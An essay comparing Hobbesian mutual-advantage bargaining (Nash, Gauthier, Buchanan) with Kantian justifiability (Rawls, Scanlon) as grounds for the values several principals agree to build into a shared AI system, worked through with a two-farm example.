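# Mutual advantage or justifiability to each person as the basis for values bargained into a shared AI

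## Several principals, one AI, and two ideas of agreement

When several people, companies or states share an AI system, they have to settle what it will pursue. Two firms may pay for a model together, a group of states may run one under a treaty, or a family may rely on one household assistant, and in each case the parties want different things from it. Anyone with a say in the matter, whether a person or a body, is a *principal*. Philosophers have two rival accounts of what could give authority to the goals that several principals choose. Both appeal to agreement, but they give different reasons why it matters.

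The problem is part of value alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divided that work into a technical part (how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to build in). He asked whether people could settle the normative part without some simply imposing their views on others.

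Gabriel pointed out that learning values from data about human behaviour does not avoid the choice, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour counts and whether to include people whose conduct is plainly unethical. The engineering is not neutral either. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and Gabriel thought it would fit most easily with moral theories that also maximize something, such as utilitarianism. A system that maximizes the principals' total satisfaction is easy to describe, but it may leave one of them with nothing.

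Agreement is attractive because it lets the principals keep disagreeing about values. Someone who wants the AI to protect a forest and someone who wants it to sell the timber need only find terms that each has reason to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, social contract theories are distinctive in holding that the agreement itself justifies the rule, without requiring an independent moral truth.

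An actual agreement binds the people who made it, but most people who live under a set of rules never agreed to them. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Contemporary theorists mostly reply that they use hypothetical agreement as a test. If suitably described people, reasoning from considerations we share, would accept a rule, then we have reason to accept it too. A shared AI could involve both actual and hypothetical agreement. The founding firms may sign a real contract, but a user who arrives ten years later can only be told that she has reason to accept the terms.

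### The Hobbesian line and the Kantian line

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that life without government would be so bad that people would each agree, for their own sake, to obey a sovereign. *Contractarianism*, which descends from him, is the view that rules are justified because self-interested people would agree to them for *mutual advantage*, meaning that each party does at least as well under the agreement as without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists the philosopher David Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan among its leading modern figures. Gauthier starts from the sceptical question of why anyone should heed a moral constraint that gets in the way of what they want. He cannot answer it by assuming that the parties already have moral motives, since their agreement has to produce morality.

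He also assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. This protects a party who cares about the other side, because she can lose out in the bargain if her concern for them influences it. The philosopher Susan Dimock has pressed this point for women whose upbringing taught them to put others first. But real people do care about each other, and they may see no reason to comply with a bargain struck on behalf of people who don't.

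*Contractualism* descends from Immanuel Kant and begins with the equal moral standing of persons. It holds that rules are justified if no one could reasonably reject them, which makes them justifiable to each person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the standard version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes it from contractarianism by motive. Contractarians want to justify themselves to others only because doing so gets others to cooperate, while contractualists see the wish to live on terms one can justify as part of being a moral agent.

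A large company might share an AI with a small one because it needs the small one's data. On the Hobbesian view, the large company has reason to offer acceptable terms for as long as it needs the data, while on the Kantian view it owes the small company justifiable terms even after the data has lost its value.

Defenders of the Hobbesian view argue that it is robust. Hume advised designing institutions as if every person were a knave, though he didn't believe that everyone is, and an agreement that benefits each party is more likely to survive if one of them turns out to be a knave. This seems to me the right place to start for agreements between rival states. Opponents argue that terms written for knaves don't suit anyone else. Parties who trust one another may have better options than resolute egoists could reach, and someone who keeps an agreement only while it benefits them is doing the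 right thing for the wrong reason.

Each approach also has a problem with its starting point. Contractualists start from moral premises, so they have little to say to a principal who asks why the others should matter to it. If contractarians put moral limits on the situation from which bargaining begins, morality no longer comes entirely from the agreement, but if they set no limits, the result may follow the principle that the philosopher John Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

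### Rawls's original position

Rawls's proposal in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) lies between the two lines. He imagines an *original position*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as free and equal persons jointly committing themselves to principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their personal characteristics, social circumstances and ideas of a good life, but leaves them general knowledge of psychology, economics and the other sciences. They choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice, and Rawls argued that they would pick two principles. The first secures equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible.

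In John Locke's social contract, the parties know their sex, wealth and talents. Rawls observed that women, and men without property, could rationally give up their equal political rights in that situation, because they would still be better off under a propertied few than in the state of nature. Everyone would gain and agree to the terms, yet the result would be a class state. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to prevent this by hiding these facts from the parties, so that nobody can tailor the terms to their own advantage. Rawls held that the fairness of this situation carries over to whatever the parties choose in it.

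People in the original position reason about their own interests, much as Hobbes's people do. But the veil of ignorance is a moral device that makes them look after everyone, since each party might turn out to be anyone. Scanlon uses no veil, so his parties know who they are. They take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

Most surveys therefore class Rawls as a Kantian. Wong (2017), in *Is Rawls Really a Kantian Contractarian?*, calls him a hybrid instead. Rawls recognized two independent standards of practical reasoning, the rational (pursuing one's own ends well) and the reasonable (dealing with others on terms they can accept), and he wanted principles that satisfy both. I think Wong is right that Rawls relies on both standards. But Wong grants that the reasonable takes priority for Rawls when the two conflict, which puts the original position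 closer to Scanlon than to Gauthier.

### Two words that writers use loosely

The terms "contractarianism" and "contractualism" became distinct gradually, and usage has never fully settled. Scanlon put "contractualism" in the title of an essay in 1982, and Darwall (2002), in *Contractualism/Contractarianism*, collected Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant alongside Gauthier, Rawls and Scanlon under both names. Wong calls Scanlon's view "Kantian contractarianism", and "contractualism" has both a narrow sense tied to Scanlon and a broad one covering any morality based on agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the social contract keeps the distinction but notes that the views within each camp often differ as much as the camps do.

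Writers on AI often use "contractualist" for both ideas, so the label is a poor guide to which one a proposal uses. It is safer to check whether the proposal models parties bargaining for what they want or is based on what someone could justify to each person affected.

### The bargaining problem

The Hobbesian idea has a precise mathematical form. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash considered two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way but prefer different deals.

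The model needs two inputs, which Roth (1977) states in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*. The *feasible set* is all combinations of utility the parties could reach together. The *fallback*, which game theorists call the disagreement point, is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

*Utility* here is a number that represents a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. If Ben is indifferent between a policy and a fair coin toss between his best and worst outcomes, the policy's utility is halfway between the utilities of those two outcomes. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Because the parties can also agree to choose between two policies by tossing a weighted coin, any point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible.

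Most feasible sets contain many outcomes that leave both parties better off than the fallback, so mutual advantage by itself rarely picks one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. If the fallback gives the two parties *a* and *b*, the rule selects the feasible pair (*x*, *y*), with neither party below the fallback, that makes (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) as large as possible. Nash proved that it is the only rule to satisfy four conditions:

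- No other feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility does not change which policy the rule selects.
- Removing options that the rule would not have selected does not change the selection.

Roth showed that the first condition can be replaced by individual rationality, which requires that each party gain over the fallback, without changing the result. This helps the contractarian, because a strict form of mutual advantage, combined with the other three conditions, then guarantees efficiency. But the conditions are open to dispute. The philosopher John Thrasher, for example, has argued that the symmetry requirement does not fit the traditional model of the social contract, and without it the other conditions probably don't yield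 a unique answer.

The *equal-gains solution* is the best feasible outcome at which all parties gain equally over the fallback. Economists call it the egalitarian solution. In 1977, Ehud Kalai generalized it to proportional solutions, which keep the gains in a fixed ratio that need not be one to one. Gauthier proposed another rule, minimax relative concession, based on how much of their best possible gain each party gives up.

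The Nash and equal-gains rules rest on different views of what utilities mean. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a division at the core of bargaining theory. On Nash's view, utilities represent only each person's own preferences. The equal-gains rule, like the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities, needs them to measure something real, so that ten units for one person can be compared with ten for another.

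### Ana, Ben and Chandra

Suppose Ana and Ben own neighbouring farms and share one AI system that runs the water and the planting for both. Without an agreement, the system stays off and each gets a utility of 0. We write this fallback as (0, 0), with Ana's utility first. The best available policies give utilities on the straight lines joining (0, 60), (60, 45) and (120, 0). Ana can gain more from the system than Ben can, and raising her utility from 0 to 60 lowers his by only 15.

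| Rule | Ana | Ben | Product of gains | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 60 | 45 | 2,700 | 105 |
| Equal gains | 48 | 48 | 2,304 | 96 |
| Largest sum | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

On the first stretch of the frontier, Ben gets 60 minus a quarter of what Ana gets, so at the equal-gains point each gets 48.

The Nash solution is (60, 45), where the product of the two gains is highest. Moving there from (48, 48) raises Ana's gain by 25 percent and cuts Ben's by about 6 percent, so the product goes up. Just past (60, 45), the rate worsens, and Ben loses three quarters of a unit for each unit Ana gains. One unit is a sixtieth of Ana's 60, and three quarters of a unit is a sixtieth of Ben's 45, so the percentage changes cancel and the product stops rising. Both fallbacks are 0, so Ana's larger gain comes from the shape of the frontier rather than a better outside option.

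The policy (120, 0) has the largest sum, so a system that maximized total utility would choose it. It gives Ben no more than he would have had with the system switched off.

Doubling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, and the Nash solution still selects the same policy. The equal-gains solution moves to a different one, worth 72 to Ana and, in Ben's original units, 36 to him. The policy with the largest sum also changes, to the one originally worth (60, 45). Anyone who favours equal gains or the largest sum must therefore explain how Ana's units compare with Ben's. Nash's rule doesn't need that comparison, but it ignores how much each of them stands to gain compared with the other.

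We can apply the original position to the same frontier if we grant that the units are comparable. Someone who does not know whether she will be Ana or Ben, and considers each equally likely, expects 60 from (120, 0), 52.5 from the Nash policy and 48 from equal gains, so she picks (120, 0). The economist John Harsanyi argued for this kind of reasoning, which leads to the highest average utility. Someone who looks only at what the worse-off person gets compares 0, 45 and 48, and picks equal gains. Saglam, an economist, credits Rawls with recommending the equal-gains solution. Rawls's view does resemble it, though he measured people's shares in rights, income and other all-purpose goods instead of utility. So the veil of ignorance does not determine the target unless we also know how the people behind it treat risk.

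Chandra lives downstream and has no say over the AI. Let his utility be 0 if Ana and Ben never switch the system on, and let his units be comparable with theirs. In version (a), the policy they agree on draws down his well and lowers his utility by 30. In version (b), it leaves his well alone but withholds a benefit of 30, such as forecasts the system could have sent him. Ana and Ben could fix either problem by giving up 5 each, which would move them from (60, 45) under the Nash policy to (55, 40), still far above their fallback. Chandra would go from −30 to 0 in version (a) and from 0 to 30 in version (b). He gains 30 either way, but only the uncorrected policy in version (a) leaves him worse off than if the AI had never run.

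## Gauthier's bargain among rational individuals

Mutual advantage leaves Ana and Ben with a frontier of many acceptable policies and no reason to choose one over another. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to supply that reason without adding a moral premise. He argued that self-interested people who bargain rationally will settle on one particular division, that this division is also just, and that reason then requires them to keep to it. If he was right, principals who care nothing for one another could still find fair terms for the AI they share.

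### From preference to market failure

For Gauthier, something has value for a person insofar as she prefers it, provided the preference is a considered one. A preference is considered if what she says she prefers matches what she chooses, and if the preference survives experience and reflection. Acting rationally means satisfying such preferences as fully as possible.

A considered preference need not be a moral one. Gauthier had already made this argument in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), where he imagines taking the largest piece of cake and hearing someone complain that this isn't fair. One could tell him that deep down he would rather share, or that reason requires him to count everyone's preferences equally with his own. He rejects both replies as disguised moral premises.

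Gauthier thinks morality has no role in a perfectly competitive market. Each buyer and seller does what is best for herself given what everyone else does, and the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. But this reasoning takes as given what each person owns when trading starts, so the initial ownership could still be morally objectionable even if the trading is not.

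Real markets fail where people can push costs onto others. In the 1979 essay, several factories each find it cheapest to discharge their waste into the air, but the smoke does them more total damage than they save. No factory gains by stopping alone. If all of them stopped, they would be better off as a group, though a factory that is harmed little by the smoke, or whose alternative is expensive, would need compensation from the rest.

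The remedy is cooperation, which Gauthier defines as agreeing on a single joint strategy instead of choosing separate ones. Ana and Ben's shared system is a joint strategy, since one policy governs both farms. But many levels of compensation would leave every factory better off, so the factories have to bargain over which to adopt. Each is also tempted to keep polluting while the others stop. To counter this, Gauthier proposes constrained maximization, a disposition to keep fair agreements with people who share the disposition.

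### Claims and concessions

The bargain begins from an initial bargaining position, Gauthier's name for the fallback. Each party then claims the most she could get while the others still do at least as well as their fallbacks. The claims almost always conflict, so the parties have to give something up, and Gauthier measures how much by a fraction:

relative concession = (best claim − outcome) / (best claim − fallback)

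A party who gets everything she claimed has a relative concession of 0, and one who gains nothing from the agreement has a relative concession of 1. Under the rule of *minimax relative concession*, the parties choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

Ana's best claim is 120 and Ben's is 60. Under the rule, Ana gets 72 and Ben gets 36, so she gives up 48 of her 120 and he gives up 24 of his 60.

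| Policy | Ana concedes | Ben concedes | Larger concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax relative concession (72, 36) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nash solution (60, 45) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Equal gains (48, 48) | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Largest sum (120, 0) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling Ben's numbers doubles both the top and the bottom of his fraction, so the fraction stays the same. Gauthier's rule, like Nash's, therefore doesn't require comparing Ana's units with Ben's.

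For two parties, the rule gives the same result as a solution that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. They combine the two parties' best claims into an "ideal point", here (120, 60), which no policy can reach, and draw a straight line to it from the fallback. Every point on the line gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain. Each party concedes the remaining fraction, so both concede equally in proportion. The line crosses the frontier at (72, 36), where each concedes 40 percent. Moving along the frontier in either direction raises one party's concession above 40 percent, so no other point on it has a smaller maximum concession.

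With more than two parties, concessions may not be equal. Suppose a third neighbour, Dev, would gain 10 from any policy without reducing what the others gain. Equalizing concessions would mean throwing away 4 of his 10 to match Ana and Ben. Gauthier's rule, together with his requirement that the outcome be Pareto-optimal, lets Dev keep all 10. Concessions are equal only under certain assumptions, and *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) argues that more are needed than Gauthier first thought.

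Kalai and Smorodinsky disagreed with Nash about how better options should affect a bargain. If Ana and Ben's frontier were a straight line from (0, 60) to (120, 0), both rules would select (60, 30). Suppose engineers then improve the system so that the frontier bulges out to (60, 45), as in the example. For any amount Ben might demand between the two extremes, more is now left for Ana. The Nash solution nevertheless gives the whole improvement to Ben, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ana 12 more and Ben 6 more. Their monotonicity condition requires that Ana gain something when her options improve in this way and both people's best claims stay the same.

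Under Gauthier's rule, options nobody would choose can alter the result. If a regulator banned every policy worth more than 100 to Ana, (72, 36) would still be available, but her best claim would fall to 100 and the equal-concession outcome would move to about (67, 40). The Nash solution would not change. Gauthier's rule therefore gives Ana a reason to keep extravagant options available purely to support her claim, which seems a defect in a rule for self-interested parties.

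### The Lockean proviso

Suppose Ana would have 40 without an agreement, while Ben would still have 0. Her best claim remains 120, but Ben's falls from 60 to 50 because he can no longer propose anything that leaves her below 40. Equal concessions of about 45 percent now lead to about (84, 27). Ana gets 12 more than before and Ben 9 less, although what the AI can do has not changed.

In 1979 Gauthier imagined a planet with two islands. The Purple People live in an ideally just society, and the Green People have squandered their resources and face collapse. The Greens cannot cross the ocean or retaliate against an attack. A faction of the Purples, whom he calls Hobbists, reason that if there is no agreement, the Purples' best course is to kill the Greens and take their island. Since the Purples would do better that way than under any deal, mutual advantage gives them no reason to bargain. Gauthier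 thought the Hobbists were wrong, but he admitted that he had no defence against them without some constraint on the no-agreement baseline.

*Morals by Agreement* restricts the starting point for bargaining with the *Lockean proviso*. John Locke had written that people who appropriate land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier adapted Robert Nozick's reading of this phrase into a ban on bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. The initial bargaining position may not include anything a party gained that way. Gauthier therefore rejected Buchanan's proposal to start from whatever people end up with when they don't cooperate, since even a slave contract can be mutually advantageous from that position. He also rejected Harsanyi's proposal to start from the point where each side carries out its most effective threats.

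The source of Ana's 40 now matters. If she grows it herself on her own land, it belongs in her fallback and (84, 27) stands. If she gets it by draining Ben's pond, Ben ends up below 0, say at −40. A bargain from (40, −40) would end at about (93, 20), so Ana would gain both from raising her own fallback and from lowering Ben's. The proviso resets the fallback to (0, 0), and the bargain returns to (72, 36).

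The proviso also protects Chandra in version (a), where Ana and Ben gain by drawing down his well. In version (b) they only withhold forecasts, which does not worsen his situation, so the proviso gives him no claim. He also cannot demand a concession, since he brings nothing to the bargain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a self-interested party should accept the proviso because people will not reliably keep an agreement that began in coercion. This gives Ana a good reason to respect Ben's pond, since she needs him to honour the deal for years. It does little to protect Chandra, whom nobody asks to comply with anything, or the Greens. Their protection seems to rest on the proviso as a moral rule in its own right.

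In *Gauthier and Nash*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (1988) found the arguments for the proviso ad hoc and was uneasy with selecting a starting point at all. He thought that a proper description of the situation should make the starting point inevitable. He also rejected Gauthier's reason for ignoring threats, which was that rational people would never carry them out. Binmore replied that rational bargainers always reach agreement, but that the terms depend on what would happen if they did not.

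### Why equal concessions?

Gauthier's 1979 argument for his rule starts from the premise that somebody must concede at least the minimax amount for any agreement to happen. Whatever policy is rational for one bargainer is rational for all of them, so if it were rational for Ana to refuse to concede that much, it would be rational for everyone to refuse, and there would be no agreement. An agreement benefits her, so refusing cannot be rational. Conceding more cannot be rational either, because nobody needs to.

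The 1986 version appeals more directly to equal rationality. It holds that no one can expect a rational person to make a concession unless he would make a similar one himself. Binmore was attracted to the idea that a rational person should not expect others to do what he would refuse to do in identical circumstances. But Ana and Ben are not in identical circumstances, so Gauthier needs their circumstances to be equivalent and relative concession to be the right measure of equivalence.

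In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed another measure, which is what each side would lose by accepting the other's current offer, as a fraction of what it would gain from its own. Suppose Ana insists on (72, 36) and Ben on (60, 45). If Ana gives in, she loses 12 out of 72, about 17 percent. If Ben gives in, he loses 9 out of 45, or 20 percent. Ana would lose the smaller fraction, so on Zeuthen's principle she makes the next concession, and concessions of this kind lead to the Nash solution. Zeuthen's measure is as independent of units as Gauthier's, so equal rationality alone does not determine which of them Ana and Ben should use.

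Nalebuff (2019) describes how, in practice, negotiators can measure gains over the fallback or sacrifices from the ideal, and how each side picks the measure that favours it when the two lead to different outcomes. Ana would talk about sacrifices and Ben about gains.

Binmore considered Zeuthen's principle obsolete as well. He wanted to write down each move the parties can make and work out what they would do out of ordinary self-interest, without any special principles of bargaining. Economists call this the Nash program. In its best-known model, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two people take turns making proposals until one accepts, and delay makes every deal worth less to both.

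Suppose each round of delay takes 10 percent off the value of a deal. If Ana goes first, she proposes about (65.8, 40.7). Ben accepts, because the best proposal he could make in the next round would give him 45.2, which is worth only 40.7 to him now. If Ben goes first, he proposes about (59.2, 45.2), and Ana accepts for the same reason. The two opening proposals have the same product of gains, about 2,675. If each round of delay takes off only 1 percent, the proposals move to about (60.6, 44.6) and (60.0, 45.0). As the loss per round approaches zero, both proposals converge on (60, 45), the Nash solution.

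In this model, equal rationality also does not guarantee equal treatment. Ana and Ben are both perfectly rational, but if Ben discounts the future at three times Ana's rate, her gain gets three times the weight of his in the product, and they settle at (90, 22.5).

Binmore used the same model to distinguish two kinds of fallback, what the parties receive while they are still arguing and what they get if one of them walks out for good. If Ana earns her 40 while the talks continue, the bargain moves to (80, 30). If she could earn it only by walking out, the bargain stays at (60, 45), because she already gets more than 40 there and her threat to leave is not credible. Gauthier's rule gives her 84 in both cases.

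In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin constructed a strategic model that supports Gauthier's rule. Both players simultaneously name a probability, and whoever names the higher one proposes an outcome. If the other player agrees, a referee holds a lottery that delivers the outcome with that probability and otherwise leaves both players at the fallback. If she refuses, she makes a counter-proposal at the same odds, and a second refusal ends the game at the fallback. This game leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Binmore thought the rules unnatural, and asked who had organized the game and what made the players obey the referee. Principals who share an AI might find a neutral referee easier to imagine, since the AI could run the lottery. But they would first have to agree to play Moulin's game instead of Rubinstein's, and Ben would have no reason to, since he gets 36 from Moulin's and 45 from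 Rubinstein's.

A defender of Gauthier could say that Rubinstein predicts how haggling ends, whereas Gauthier describes an ideal bargain for judging real arrangements. Binmore himself said that the Nash solution has no merit as an ethical concept and only predicts what individual optimizers would do. In the 1979 essay Gauthier also argued that his rule is fair, since under it nobody profits by making another accept a smaller share of the possible gain than anyone needs to accept. But he cannot rely on fairness alone, because he set out to show that people with no interest in fairness would choose the rule anyway. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, argued that he had built the moral result into his assumptions, because assuming that the bargainers pursue mutual advantage amounts to giving each of them equal bargaining power.

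### What Gauthier later gave up

Gauthier answered his critics for some years, but according to Uzan-Milofsky, he stopped defending the details of *Morals by Agreement* in 1993 while remaining a contractarian. During the 1990s he decided that the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating whatever the other does, was the wrong model of the problem. He turned to the assurance game, in which each party does best by cooperating if she can trust the others to do the same. He also replaced his bargainers with "deliberators", who care more about the structure of their society than about dividing a surplus.

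"Twenty-Five On", published in *Ethics* in 2013, makes the break explicit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier no longer treats the grounding of morality as a bargaining problem or the parties as maximizers, even constrained ones. He now treats them as Pareto-optimizers, who refuse to leave benefits of cooperation unclaimed. He regards this as a different account of rational action that does not add a motive to self-interest.

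Gauthier now calls the rule *maximin proportionate gain*, but the formula has hardly changed. A party's proportionate gain is what she gains over a payoff that gives her none of the benefits of cooperation, divided by the most she could have gained. The rule selects the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. That outcome is still (72, 36). Ana gains 72 out of a possible 120 and Ben 36 out of 60, so each has a proportionate gain of 60 percent, which is 100 percent minus the relative concession. Gauthier had already shown in 1979 that minimizing the largest concession and maximizing the smallest relative advantage are equivalent. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, likewise treats minimax relative concession, maximin relative benefit and maximin proportionate gain as successive names for one principle.

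Gauthier also kept the core of the proviso. In a review of *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier's collected essays of 2022, the philosopher Paul Hurley finds that the late work retains both the ban on making oneself better off by making another worse off and the principle of proportional gain. So Gauthier gave up only his derivation of the principle, the claim that people who maximize in the ordinary sense would reach it by bargaining. Moehler agrees with him that orthodox rational choice theory cannot justify the principle.

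Gauthier argued for the new starting point by pointing to an implausible implication of the standard theory of rational choice. Two prisoners who both reason correctly under that theory will both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. He could not accept that a fully rational interaction might waste benefits in this way. In *Rational cooperation*, McClennen (2012) made the related complaint that Nash and Harsanyi's bargaining theory adds cooperation to a theory of people who don't cooperate. He doubted that people following such a theory could fully realize the gains from cooperating.

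Even if Ana and Ben accept all this, it only narrows their choice to the Pareto frontier, which includes the Nash solution, equal gains, the largest sum and (72, 36). In the later essays, as Hurley reports them, Gauthier requires the parties to secure mutual advantage fairly as well as efficiently. He explains fairness in terms of proportional gain, but allows that a different conception could serve if it were relatively efficient and relatively fair. On that basis, Ben could propose (60, 45). Ana could no longer call him irrational and would have to argue that her 72 is fairer.

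## Buchanan's constitution agreed from existing power

Gauthier corrected the fallback before the bargaining began, but Buchanan refused to, because he thought nobody stands outside a society with the authority to do so. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) asked what unequal and self-interested people would agree to from their existing positions. He wanted to show that individual rights could emerge even from unequal beginnings, since a case for a free society that assumes people are naturally equal fails if they turn out not to be.

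### From anarchy to a constitution

The chapter *Constitutional Contract* puts two people, A and B, on an island without law. If each left the other alone, A would put in six units of effort and get ten bananas, and B would put in five and get twelve. But each can do better by taking some of the other's store, so each has to spend effort guarding his own. They adjust until neither can gain by changing how much he produces, guards and steals. Buchanan calls what each then ends up with the *natural distribution*, a term he took from the economist Winston Bush.

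Nobody has rights at this point, but each person knows roughly what he will end up with. Buchanan argued that people can begin to make contracts only then, because no one has a definite position to bargain from until the struggle settles.

The first agreement is to disarm. A raids and guards less in exchange for B doing the same, which gives both more time to grow food. Neither has to admit that the other deserves what he holds. Buchanan considered doing without a state, but Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economic thinkers, reports that he agreed with Hobbes that orderly anarchy was unworkable.

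The parties then need to decide who owns what. Locke's answer was that people own what they produce. Buchanan gave this rule no special standing, though he thought people might settle on it because it is simple and obvious. They will do so only if each prefers it to the natural distribution, and a poor producer who is good at raiding may not. Suppose B has bad land and lives largely by stealing A's harvest. He would lose under Locke's rule, so he would not agree to it. A must first give B enough goods or land that he does better by farming and respecting A's property than by stealing. A can still gain because the raids stop. Buchanan thus derives some redistribution from B's ability to steal, without appealing to justice.

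Buchanan calls the whole settlement the *constitutional contract*. Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* lists its four elements as the disarmament agreement, a definition of rights, limits on a "protective state" that enforces the contract, and decision rules for a "productive state". The productive state supplies public goods such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they paid. Ordinary trade and votes on public spending come afterwards, under the contract.

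The parties can trade one element off against another. Someone who does nearly as well in anarchy might sign without any gift of land if he expects a low income and the contract pays for public services through a progressive income tax.

### Unanimity from the status quo

The parties may let a majority decide everyday matters, but they can change the constitution only if everyone agrees. They start from the status quo, by which Buchanan meant the rules and holdings that exist today, whatever their history.

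One of Buchanan's reasons, given in the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, is that anyone who wants to impose a fairer distribution over the owners' objections must name a person or body with the right to do it. He asked "who is to do the imposing?" and what contract could have given them that right. The argument is strong among rival states, which have no authority above them. It is weaker inside a country whose citizens already accept a legislature that redistributes, although Buchanan would answer that a legislature has only the powers the constitution gave it.

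He also argued that if others can change a right without its holder's consent, it was never a basic right. That may be true by definition, but it does not show which of today's holdings should count as basic rights.

Both arguments rest on his view that there is no outside standard to appeal to. "Precepts for living together are not going to be handed down from on high," Buchanan wrote. If values belong to individuals, then the evidence that a change improves things is that the people affected accept it. This test also avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, as an essay on the economics site Econlib points out, but it lets Ana and Ben sign any of (60, 45), (48, 48) or (72, 36).

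Buchanan held that we must evaluate the status quo as if it were legitimate, even if no original contract ever existed or people have broken its terms many times. He denied that he was defending the status quo as good. If Ana drained Ben's pond ten years ago, Buchanan would start the bargaining with the pond empty, whereas Gauthier would first undo the damage.

Holdings can still change by agreement. In Buchanan's example, A and B would get 10 and 2 in anarchy, and their contract gives them 15 and 7. Years later, A believes a return to anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. He fears B will stop respecting the contract, so he accepts a move to 13 and 9.

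B's 7 is still better than the 6 he would get in anarchy, so the old contract remains mutually advantageous. The pressure on A comes from what B could hope to win in a new negotiation. Buchanan called this B's "renegotiation expectations" but gave no formula for it. Dividing the new gains equally would give each of them 11, so 13 and 9 is only one of many divisions they might agree on.

The same reasoning can work against the weaker party. If A had become stronger, B might accept a cut in his 7 to avoid losing more later. Those who benefit most from the status quo may also refuse to give anything up, especially if they control the government. Buchanan expected such a refusal to invite disorder or revolution, but he admitted that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights.

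### The veil of uncertainty

Buchanan's earlier book with the economist Gordon Tullock, *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), made unanimity look easier to reach. People choosing rules that will last for decades cannot foresee how each rule will affect them in particular cases, a condition later writers call the *veil of uncertainty*. Because they might be on either side of future disputes, they have little reason to favour rules that serve one group or class.

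The book's main application was voting. *Constitutional Uncertainties*, a chapter on Buchanan and Tullock's argument, explains that people want a high threshold of agreement for proposals they oppose and a low one for proposals they support. Someone who doesn't know which kind will come up more often has to weigh the risk of being outvoted against the risk of getting nothing done. Everyone might therefore agree to let a majority decide some questions.

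Buchanan later called Rawls's setting "closely related" to his own, but the two veils work differently. Rawls's veil hides things people know about themselves. Under Buchanan's veil of uncertainty, people keep that knowledge and lack only knowledge of the future, which nobody has. This ignorance gives them a selfish reason to choose even-handed rules, and no moral argument is needed to persuade them to accept the veil.

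Under Buchanan's veil of uncertainty, Ana and Ben know whose farm is whose, but they may not know whose crops will suffer most in each of the next thirty summers. Both could then accept a charter that sends scarce water to the worse-hit field. If Ben's farm is on a hill and always dries out first, both know the rule will favour him, and Ana will want to be paid for accepting it. So the veil helps most where the parties are already alike or their luck is likely to vary, and it does little about an inequality that everyone expects to last.

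*The Calculus of Consent* also took people's existing property for granted. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan asked where property claims came from and no longer assumed that uncertainty would put people on an equal footing.

### The slave contract

If people differ enough in strength, the strong may be able to kill the weak, or let them work and then seize nearly everything they produce. Buchanan accepted that disarmament might then produce "something similar to the slave contract". The weak agree to work for the strong, and in return they keep a little more than bare subsistence, which they might not manage in anarchy. Both sides gain because they save the effort of fighting. He conceded that this was a somewhat tortuous way to interpret slavery, but said he included it to make his framework fully general.

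Buchanan was not recommending this. Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Slavery* (2017) describes how he rejected the old defense of slavery, that less capable people are better off ruled by more capable ones. He thought people may delegate decisions to agents but must remain the principals. The foreword to a later edition of *The Limits of Liberty* treats his deepest concern, respect for each person's autonomy, as Kantian rather than Hobbesian. But if respect for autonomy is why consent matters, it is hard to see why his theory should count consent given to escape a whip.

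Gauthier attacked the slave contract without relying on that moral point, arguing that freed slaves would have no reason to keep complying. They accepted the terms because the masters coerced them, and once the masters give up coercion, the slaves no longer get anything in return for their service.

Whether he is right depends on whether the masters can return to coercion. Suppose the master gets 10 and the slave 2 under coercion, and their contract gives them 15 and 7. If the master can restore the old regime, a freed slave who stops working falls from 7 back to 2, so he has the same reason to comply as he had to sign. But if the overseers have left and the slaves have organized, a return to conflict might give each side 6. The freed slave would still lose 1 by breaking the contract, but he could hold out for much better terms.

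Buchanan's account of renegotiation predicts that result, so he could accept this part of Gauthier's reply. Masters who foresaw it would keep enough force in reserve to prevent it. So a slave contract lasts only if the masters never fully disarm, and Gauthier seems right that nobody would call compliance with it voluntary.

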